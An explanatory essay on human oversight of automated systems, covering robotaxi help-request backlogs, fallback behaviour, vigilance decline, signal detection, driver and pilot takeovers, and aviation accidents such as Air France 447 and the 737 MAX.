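Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But occasionally a car sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. The power cut caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It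 said it would now send the cars information about power cuts in their area so that they could cross more decisively.

Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless network might have failed along with the power, or the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice. He also suspected that the queue of requests was handled poorly. Across the industry, he had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. When cars block one another, as some did in San Francisco, answering requests in order of arrival may achieve nothing, because the car at the front of the queue cannot move until somebody frees the one ahead of it on the road.

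In its account, Waymo confirms the backlog but does not say how many requests came in, how long responses took or how many cars stopped. Without these figures, we cannot tell how much of the delay came from having too few assistants and how much from answering requests in the wrong order.

Other critics wanted more capacity. In the Insurance Journal article, Missy Cummings, the co-author of the drone study, said the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Both argued for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. California's regulators said that month that they were looking into the incident.

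Waymo's remedy is sensible for dark traffic lights. The cars could already cross them, so they shouldn't block a street while waiting for an answer they hardly need. But Koopman's objection still stands, because the remedy removes only one cause of simultaneous requests, and the next may be wildfire smoke or a burst water main. If the cars ask less often, fewer people will also have a chance to notice when all the cars make the same mistake.

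A company can limit the damage from unforeseen causes by running fewer machines when its staff fall behind. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, calls in more staff or moves requests to another centre. Reducing the fleet works best early, because withdrawing a stuck car from service does not clear the road.

### What a machine does when nobody answers

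Some requests will go unanswered however many people a company hires, so each machine needs a fallback. The main options are to stop, carry on, go back, or hold in a state that somebody can easily undo.

Robotaxi companies mostly have their cars stop in some way. If the link fails, Waymo's cars are supposed to drive on until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and if nobody can solve the problem remotely, the company may send staff to the car. The term "minimal risk condition" covers all of these, and Smith objects that it can cover too much. For four years he has pressed for a minimum requirement in the standard that defines it. He argues that if a car merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in the class of vehicles that still depend on a person to take over.

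A car that stops as a fallback will not run anybody over, but it can still do harm if it blocks a railway crossing or the exit of a fire station. The harm also depends on how many cars stop at once. Other drivers can steer around one car waiting at a dark junction, but thirty may close the road to ambulances. An assessor who tests the fallback with one car on an empty street will miss these harms.

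Because an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, lost-link procedures typically have a drone circle for a while in case the link comes back, and then fly a stored route home or to a landing place. Circling is a good way to wait because it keeps the drone's other options open, but it can last only as long as the fuel or battery. Returning is also risky. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the emergency return command deleted the rest of the plan and drew a straight line to base, which may cross a danger area that appeared after take-off. It helps if air traffic controllers know the route in advance, because nobody can change it while the link is down.

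Carrying on is right when the machine is competent and stopping would be disruptive, as at most of those 7,000 traffic lights, but it is a bad default when the next step is irreversible. At the highest level of automation in the same simulation, the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. The waits reduced capacity least at this level, by 36%, partly because the operators no longer had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. But silence counted as consent, even when the operator was looking at another drone.

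A system can avoid much of this trouble by waiting in a reversible state, if one is available. A warehouse robot can put a doubtful parcel on a side shelf, and a program can move a file to a holding folder instead of deleting it. Someone who answers an hour later can still decide what happens to the parcel or file. A car halfway across a junction has no such option, so it should resolve any uncertainty, or ask for help, before it enters.

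### How long to wait

A machine that can carry on by itself should wait for an answer only if the answer is worth the delay. Suppose that its intended action has a 2% chance of being an error that costs 100, in whatever units the designer likes, and that the overseer's catch rate is 80%. The answer is then worth

0.02 × 100 × 0.8 = 1.6

If each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm, the machine should wait at most 1.6 minutes. All these numbers are invented, but in general the longest justified wait is the chance of an error, times the harm it would do, times the share of errors the overseer catches, divided by the harm from each minute of delay.

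The limit applies only to the remaining wait. If a machine has already waited a minute and a half, the answer is still worth waiting another 1.6 minutes for. In the invented example above, the team clears 15 requests a minute, so a new request is not worth making when more than 24 are ahead of it, and the 300th car should not have joined the queue. To apply the rule, a machine has to know the length of the queue, which takes little bandwidth to send.

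As waits get longer, barely necessary requests are the first to stop being worth making. Waymo says that its cars may ask for help even when they can confidently proceed. If the chance of an error is 0.1% instead of 2%, the answer is worth only 0.08, or about five seconds of waiting. Asking may be fine on a quiet evening when an assistant is free, but not during a power cut.

A decent fallback shortens the time the machine should wait for an answer. Going ahead alone has an expected loss of 2. Waiting has an expected loss of 1 per minute, plus 0.4 for errors the overseer misses. If the machine can pull over and abandon the trip at a loss of 1.5, that is better than going ahead, and waiting is best only if the answer will come within 1.1 minutes. False alarms lower this limit further. If the overseer wrongly blocks 5% of correct actions, at a loss of 10 each time, the expected loss from waiting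 rises by about 0.5.

Two of the inputs get worse when the queue is long. A minute's delay does more harm as traffic builds up behind a stopped car, so staff should answer that car before one waiting in a side street, even if its request came later. And an overseer with 300 requests on the screen will probably look less carefully at each. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, an answer is worth half as much, and a designer who measured the rate when the queue was short will have set the waiting time twice as long as it should be.

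## Attention, distraction and rare faults

Overseers can catch a smaller share of faults when they have little to review, as well as when they have a lot. Someone who has watched a robot behave well for an hour may stop looking at the screen, look without taking anything in, or see something odd and decide that it is probably nothing. Each of these failures leads to a missed fault, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

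### The decline over a watch

In the Second World War, British aircrew hunted German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test, published in 1948. People watched a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies book chapter, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

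Other laboratories found losses of the same size or larger. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) redraws three early curves from tests with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% of the signals to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to a little over 50%. According to the National Academies chapter, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

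It is less clear how far this applies outside the laboratory. The classic tests used faint signals that vanished at once, and Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Decline tends to be steeper when events come faster. Results for complicated displays conflict. One researcher gave people three displays to watch and found that they got worse from the first signal, while another gave people between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours. People in the second study still missed many signals throughout, so steady performance does not prove that an overseer is good at detecting faults.

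A flooded underpass that fills the robot's camera for ten seconds is easier to notice than the pointer's brief double step in Mackworth's clock test. A line that scrolls off the screen in a software agent's log is much more like that double step.

### Reliable automation and a second task

Unlike Mackworth's subjects, most overseers have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

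After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. But when watching for malfunctions was the only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. When they had other work, they seem to have shifted their attention to the tasks that needed it more, which is a fairly sensible response to a routine that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes.

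In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

People in the single-task condition monitored efficiently, which seems to conflict with Mackworth's result. Shorter sessions or clearer signals may explain the difference. Either way, an employer who tests an overseer in a quiet room learns little about how well that person will monitor while answering email.

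### Sensitivity and the threshold for raising an alarm

An overseer who reports fewer faults may have become worse at telling faults from correct actions, or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every action gives the overseer some impression of wrongness. Faults give a stronger impression on average, but some correct actions look worse than some faults. The overseer reports every action whose impression of wrongness is above a threshold.

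Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from a fault and the average impression from a correct action, in standard deviations. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve.

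A hypothetical overseer who catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of correct actions has a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. If one action in 1,000 is a fault, 100,000 actions include 100 faults and 99,900 correct actions. The overseer catches 90 of the faults and wrongly flags 4,995 of the correct actions, so under 2% of their 5,085 alarms are real.

Anyone would get tired of raising alarms that are false 98% of the time, so suppose the overseer increases the threshold until the false alarm rate is 0.1%. With the same d′, z for the catch rate becomes 2.93 − 3.09, or −0.16, and the catch rate drops to about 43.5%. About 30% of the alarms are now real, so the overseer seems to colleagues to have improved a great deal, even though more than half the faults are missed.

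Whether this was a mistake depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. The overseer has avoided nearly 4,900 false alarms and missed 46 or 47 more faults, or about 105 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The higher threshold is sensible if the faults are mislabelled holiday photos, but not if they are robots driving into water. The share of alarms that are real isn't enough to determine which threshold is right, although it is the number an annoyed manager is most likely to notice.

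### What rarity does

People raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. When the share of pictures containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably affect sensitivity. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. The true average may be smaller than 1.8, because the more precise studies found smaller shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons were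 left out for lack of data.

The shift was also larger when the experimenters told people after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always shows that no target was there, which teaches people to expect none. Overseers at work seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect of rarity on them. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people begin to apply the rare label more freely.

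Most of the experiments put a target in 2 to 5% of the pictures, and few went below 1%. The threshold rose further as targets became rarer. An overseer who sees one fault in 1,000 actions is well outside the range researchers usually test, and could do worse than their subjects.

### Reluctant or absent?

The theory assumes that the overseer looks at every action. Klein and Feltmate stress that people may stop attending for a while, and that the usual formulas then give misleading results. Suppose the invented overseer above daydreams half the time and otherwise works as before. They now catch 45% of faults and flag 2.5% of correct actions. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.83 instead of 2.93, along with a higher threshold, wrongly suggesting that the overseer has become less perceptive and more reluctant to flag actions.

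This problem recurs throughout a sixty-year dispute over the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections during a watch. Early studies disagreed about whether sensitivity falls or only the threshold rises. A 1995 review of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in most conditions. Critics replied in 2016 that people in modern tests raise so few false alarms that the false-alarm rate cannot fall further. If someone makes no false alarms in either the first or last ten minutes but catches fewer targets in the last ten, the formula gives a lower sensitivity even if the person has only become more cautious. In 2021, an analysis that avoided the formula found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses. The following year, other researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set and found more lapses but no loss of sensitivity.

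Klein and Feltmate think the loss of sensitivity should not be rejected altogether, which seems fair, but lapses deserve more attention than the textbook account gives them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If so, some of the "reluctance" in the meta-analysis may be mind wandering.

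False alarms help to distinguish a reluctant overseer from a daydreaming one. The two catch nearly the same share of faults (43.5% and 45%, respectively), but the daydreaming overseer raises 25 times as many false alarms. A manager who records only missed faults cannot tell them apart, and may lecture the daydreaming overseer about caution instead of giving them a break.

### Looking and understanding

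In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and gave no audible warning until 0.2 seconds before. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

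The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber could check its operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and it had reduced the crew from two people to one. As in the flight simulator, something else drew attention away from monitoring, in this case a phone rather than the fuel gauges. The car handled most trips without help, so looking away usually had no consequences for the operator.

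Watching the road would have helped in Tempe, but it is not always enough. In the same year Trent Victor and colleagues published a test-track study by Volvo Cars, in which 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. Then the car in front moved aside to reveal an object in the lane, and the automation did not react. Almost 30% of the drivers, as The Straits Times also reports, let the car hit it. They had their eyes on the object. Reminders had kept their gaze on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. The best explanation is that they expected the car to deal with the object until it was too late. (How long a driver needs to regain control is a separate problem.)

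The sample was only 76 drivers, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-fifths, though even a fifth would be alarming. People may also trust a car more on a test track than on a public road.

Eye tracking shows something similar in simpler tasks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 32 people searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In the ordinary condition, they missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 17.8% of the targets, which leaves about 14% that they looked at but did not report. Over two-fifths of the misses would therefore have passed any check on where the person was looking.

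### Shorter watches

Breaks have the best record against the decline over time. In Mackworth's studies, a half-hour rest reduced or removed the decline, and a telephone call could do the same. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, stopping for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Half-hour watches keep each new half hour from starting at a reduced level of attention, but they don't prevent the decline within a watch, at least half of which comes in the first 15 minutes. They also double the staff needed for each post, unless the person off watch can do other useful work, and information can be lost at each handover. Short pauses need fewer staff if the system can wait, but if it can't, someone else has to watch during them.

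*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating the people who oversee software agents and training them to recognise fatigue. This is a reasonable guess based on research into older kinds of automation. But the clock test is not a sound basis for setting the rotation interval of someone who reads an agent's plans, because that work is more varied and its faults are harder to recognise.

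### Planted events

If people miss faults because faults are rare, planting some should help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

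Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the work instead. In the eye-tracking experiment, the catch rate for real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. But the benefit depended on what they planted. In another experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and when every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding the O. The eye tracking may explain this, since it showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the targets they had been getting.

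This is awkward for anyone who oversees a system that can fail in new ways. If a delivery firm plants pictures of flooded roads, its overseers will probably get good at spotting floods. But Becker and colleagues did not find that planted examples made people either better or worse at spotting anything else.

The number of planted faults is also a problem. In the first of these experiments, real targets appeared in 10% of 250 trials, and adding 50 planted ones raised the overall share to 25%. To reach 25% where real faults occur once in 1,000 actions, a designer would have to plant more than 330 for every 1,000 real actions. Fewer might well be enough, but these experiments do not show how few. Airports already use a version of the method, in which software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags and notifies screeners as soon as they spot one. Airports use it mainly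 to train screeners and measure their competence, so its effect on the detection of real weapons is still mostly inferred from laboratory experiments.

### Gaze monitoring

A camera that detects when the overseer looks away would have addressed the immediate failure in Tempe if it had raised an alarm at the time instead of storing a recording. It would have done little to help the Volvo drivers, who were looking at the object.

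Gaze monitoring does not seem to make people search more thoroughly. Becker and colleagues report that using eye trackers to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at produced neither a more complete search nor fewer misses of rare targets. Gaze monitoring is worth having where the main danger is that overseers will look at their phones or fall asleep. But it intrudes on staff and creates false confidence, because a record of open eyes pointed at the screen looks like evidence of oversight.

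### Alarms

An automatic alarm doesn't get bored, but one with the hypothetical overseer's original catch rate and false alarm rate would be wrong just as often. People soon learn to ignore such an alarm or switch it off.

A quieter alarm is liable to make the overseer complacent, since the routine in the flight simulator was itself an automatic fault detector. In an invented example, an overseer working alone catches 80% of faults. The firm adds an alarm that catches 70%, and the overseer, now busy with other things, catches 30% of what the alarm misses. Together they catch 79%, fewer than the overseer caught alone. An alarm helps only if it catches more faults than the overseer stops catching, and a firm that tests the two separately will not find out whether it does.

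### Giving the overseer something to do

Because boredom seems to be the problem, many designers want to give the overseer another task. The evidence is inconsistent. Making the monitoring task more demanding has sometimes prevented a decline, but only up to a rather low level of difficulty, after which performance dropped and the decline returned. In the flight simulator, the extra tasks drew people's attention away from the automation. An extra task probably helps if it makes the person look at what they are overseeing, and harms if it draws their attention elsewhere. Asking a robot's overseer to predict the robot's next turn is therefore more likely to help than asking them to file invoices, though these experiments did not test that comparison.

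Changing the question may also help. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was there, and the effect of rarity vanished. But they picked something every time, although the great majority of pictures had no target. When another team added a second step, in which people said whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. An overseer could still use the first step to choose which of an agent's forty actions to investigate. That requires one investigation per batch, nearly always of an action that turns out to be fine, and it works only if the investigation brings new evidence, such as the file itself, instead of having the same tired person look at the same screen again.

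## Handing control to a driver or a pilot

An overseer who notices a fault may still have to take the controls to correct it. A system often hands control to a person because it has reached the limit of what it can do. Researchers usually measure takeover time, the time from the system's request to the person's first control action. This is easy to record, but it does not show whether the person understands the situation, since a driver can turn the steering wheel without knowing what is in the next lane.

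### From the alert to a good manoeuvre

Suppose a man is reading messages on his phone while his car drives itself along a motorway. The car detects roadworks and signals him to take over.

A driver who is reading on his phone when the take-over request comes has to notice it, stop reading, find somewhere to put the phone, and get his hands to the wheel and his feet to the pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms from the other task to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. The driver also has to look at the road and mirrors and work out the other cars' positions and speeds. He can then make an informed choice between braking and changing lanes, but he still has to carry out the manoeuvre smoothly.

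Drivers don't finish each step before they start the next. Many studies count a takeover as soon as the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake a tenth of the way down. Across the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Understanding the traffic takes longer. In a 2017 laboratory study, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed people animated clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. Longer clips helped people place the cars, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

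The average driver therefore acts well before they could have a full picture of the traffic. That may be enough to brake behind a lorry stopped straight ahead. A lane change is riskier because it depends on how fast the cars behind are approaching, which people seem to work out last.

### How long drivers take

The 129 studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average is a poor guide to any one situation. Studies that changed only one condition are more useful, and the table shows what Zhang and colleagues found in them.

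| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning, against a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, against none* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something hands-free, against no other task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
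| Alert with sound or vibration, against a visual one only* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers who get a longer warning take control more slowly because they have more time. In one study, people who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver who isn't in a hurry may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first, and designers should want this.

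The delay from a handheld device has no such benefit, but its size is uncertain. In a statistical model that allowed for other differences between the studies, holding a device raised the estimated takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, less than half the increase in the table. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest that a mounted display may be safer.

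A newer meta-analysis, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), found that most of the factors it examined had no significant effect across different scenarios. It would therefore be a mistake to add up the rows of the table to predict a particular driver's takeover time.

The averages are probably too optimistic for ordinary driving. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, and people take over about one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. A driver who has to take over only once a year will have had little recent practice. The averages also left out people who never reacted. However, only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers may react more slowly in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, which would make the averages too pessimistic.

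### Quick takeovers that go badly

An earlier review of eleven studies, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that longer warnings led to slower but better takeovers. Engineers who chose the warning time that produced the fastest takeovers would therefore choose a very short one. In some experiments with short warnings or a heavy mental workload, people responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently.

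Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by how hard the car brakes or swerves, how close it comes to a collision and how far it strays from its path. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews evidence that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner. However, they did not reliably take over sooner, especially in complex situations, and they did not reliably take over better. In a 2021 study by Agrawal and Peeta, awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on its quality, while mental stress made it worse.

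One possible reason is that the traffic has changed by the time the driver acts, so what they knew earlier helps less than having the mental capacity to look again. Awareness is hard to measure, though, and may matter more than the results suggest. A driver who doesn't know about the motorcycle beside them is in danger however calm they are.

Designers who look only at takeover speed can also miss other improvements. Alerts that indicate where the hazard is did not shorten average takeover times, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they could still lead to better manoeuvres.

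### The slowest drivers

Some drivers take much longer than average to take over, and they are the ones who crash. A designer therefore can't conclude from an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that allowing seven seconds is safe.

As an illustration, suppose that takeover times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the spread, the standard deviation of the logarithms, be 0.5. The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is then

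1 − Φ(ln(t / 2.5) / 0.5)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its middle. For t = 7, that number is 2.06, and 2% of drivers take longer. If distraction doubles the median to 5 seconds, the number drops to 0.67, and 25% take longer.

A spread of 0.48 is realistic. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 1.123 times the median, which is the ratio for lognormal times with that spread. Doubling the median is probably too pessimistic for a driver holding a phone. If the phone adds a quarter to the median, roughly as in their statistical model, about 5% of drivers take longer than seven seconds. If it adds 1.33 seconds, as in the table, 11% do. Either way, the share of late drivers grows much faster than the average time.

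A longer warning gives most of these drivers enough time to take over, but it doesn't help someone who stays asleep. With ten seconds' warning, the formula gives a late takeover for only about 0.3% of the undistracted drivers. If 1% of drivers are asleep and don't wake up, they will account for nearly four-fifths of the late takeovers, and another five seconds will hardly help. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe warning time for a similar reason, because crashes may come from rare, extreme takeover times and averages cannot show how rare those are.

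### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for approving cars that control their own steering and speed for long periods. The first version, which came into force in January 2021, limited such cars to 60 kilometres an hour. The March 2023 version allows 130 kilometres an hour on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation.

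When such a car needs its driver, it issues a "transition demand" and carries on driving. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it may not begin to do so until at least 10 seconds after the demand began. The driver can still take over while the car is stopping.

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. If the car can predict that the driver will have to take over, for instance at a motorway exit, it has to alert the driver early enough to stop before that point. At 130 kilometres an hour, this means more than half a kilometre ahead, unless the car slows down in the meantime.

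If a load falls off a lorry ahead, the car must demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects the hazard, which may be only two seconds away. The driver is not expected to deal with a hazard that close. The regulation requires the car itself to make an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

Severe failures are an exception. If the braking system fails or the car loses power, for example, the car may begin to stop at once and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. The driver may then have the least time to take over when the car is least able to operate safely on its own.

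The car also has to check that someone is available to take over. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a driver fell asleep just after the last sign, 55 seconds could pass before the car began to stop. At full speed it would travel 2 kilometres in that time, which is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself.

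As soon as the car issues a transition demand, it must switch off any entertainment on its built-in displays, but the rule does not cover a phone in the driver's hand. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it gives up control. This check is sensible, but an attentive driver may still need several seconds to work out what is around the car.

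### When the computer makes the decisions

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied how people's understanding changes when a computer decides for them. People made navigation decisions for a car trip, either alone or with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. At the lower levels of automation, the program gave advice or needed the person's agreement, and at the highest level it decided by itself. The program then failed, and people had to decide alone.

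People who had worked with full automation made decisions more slowly just after it failed than people who had worked by hand. They also understood the situation less well, although they had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others. These losses were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching someone else's solution.

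This is a problem for handovers that rely on a good display. Participants in the experiment had seen the information they needed, but they hadn't had to act on it. The experiment involved no steering or danger and measured only the first decisions after a failure, so it doesn't show how long the disadvantage lasts. It does suggest that overseers should make some of the decisions while the system is still working, even if the system could make them faster.

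### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needed reliable speed readings, so it switched off, and the automatic control of engine thrust switched off soon after. One of the two co-pilots announced almost immediately that he had the controls, according to the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Takeovers are usually measured by how quickly the human responds, and by that measure this one was excellent.

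He then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

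In level cruise, the crew could have dealt with the lost airspeed by keeping the nose angle and engine power about where they were. But the co-pilots had not practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The BEA also described how the surprise of the disconnection disrupted the crew's work. The same loss of data had also switched off the computer functions that normally prevent a stall.

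The pilots had no useful warning before the handover. The system disengaged because its sensors had failed, and the pilots then had to rely on the same sensors for information they needed to fly. Average takeover times for drivers who can see the road are therefore a poor guide to such a case.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had an automatic function that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In each accident, one faulty sensor set off the function repeatedly. The pilots were already holding the controls, and they had to recognise what the automation was doing and switch off the electric motors that moved the tail.

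Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and respond correctly. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption, which had reproduced the nose-down movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. The real failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to pick out the important problem while all these warnings were active, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

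The Board recommended that manufacturers consider every alert and indication that could accompany a failure when they estimate how pilots will respond. Engineers who test a takeover with only one alert would make the same mistake. If a car's camera fails, the car may issue a takeover request, show a fault message and brake, all within two seconds. A test of the request alone will make drivers' responses look better than they would be in a real failure.

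### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge worried that people who mostly watch would lose their physical skill at the controls. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly still good, even though many said they seldom practised. When the automation wasn't doing the thinking for them, they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising an instrument failure.

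Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew did better at these tasks, which fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation. The result weakens Bainbridge's warning about manual skills, at least for people who learned to fly by hand before relying on automation. It is weak evidence about people who have hardly ever done the job manually. It also means that an hour of hand-flying in clear weather may train the wrong skill if someone else has already worked out where to go.

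Surprise makes pilots perform worse even when they have kept their skills. In a 2013 study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots dealt well with stalls, wind shear and engine failures in the form they knew from training. When the same events came without the usual cues, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from one pilot to another. In 2017 Annemarie Landman and colleagues had pilots recover from an expected and an unexpected simulated stall. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall was unexpected.

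A pilot who passes an expected test has shown that they can carry out the procedure, but not that they would recognise when to use it. Varying the timing and form of failures in training would test that recognition better.

### One pilot awake

Large passenger jets in Europe need two pilots in the cockpit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been studying flights on which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The aim was to match the safety of two-pilot flying. In the version researchers tested, the second pilot was away for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and hear what had happened.

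In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined two simulator experiments, a large survey and earlier research for EASA. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. One reason is sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

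European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and advises that the pilot wait another 20 minutes after waking before taking control. Most pilots in one experiment found a fixed recovery period hard to respect once something had gone wrong, particularly if the captain had just woken up. Rutten and colleagues expect poor compliance in real emergencies too. Letting pilots judge their own readiness doesn't solve this, because people overestimate how well they have recovered.

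The pilot who stays awake also needs monitoring. In the simulator, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In an older study, pilots took 90 seconds on average, and sometimes four minutes, to notice a subtle incapacitation simulated by the colleague beside them. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that detects incapacitation as well as another pilot does. A second pilot also checks decisions. When a passenger fell ill, one pilot who was alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.

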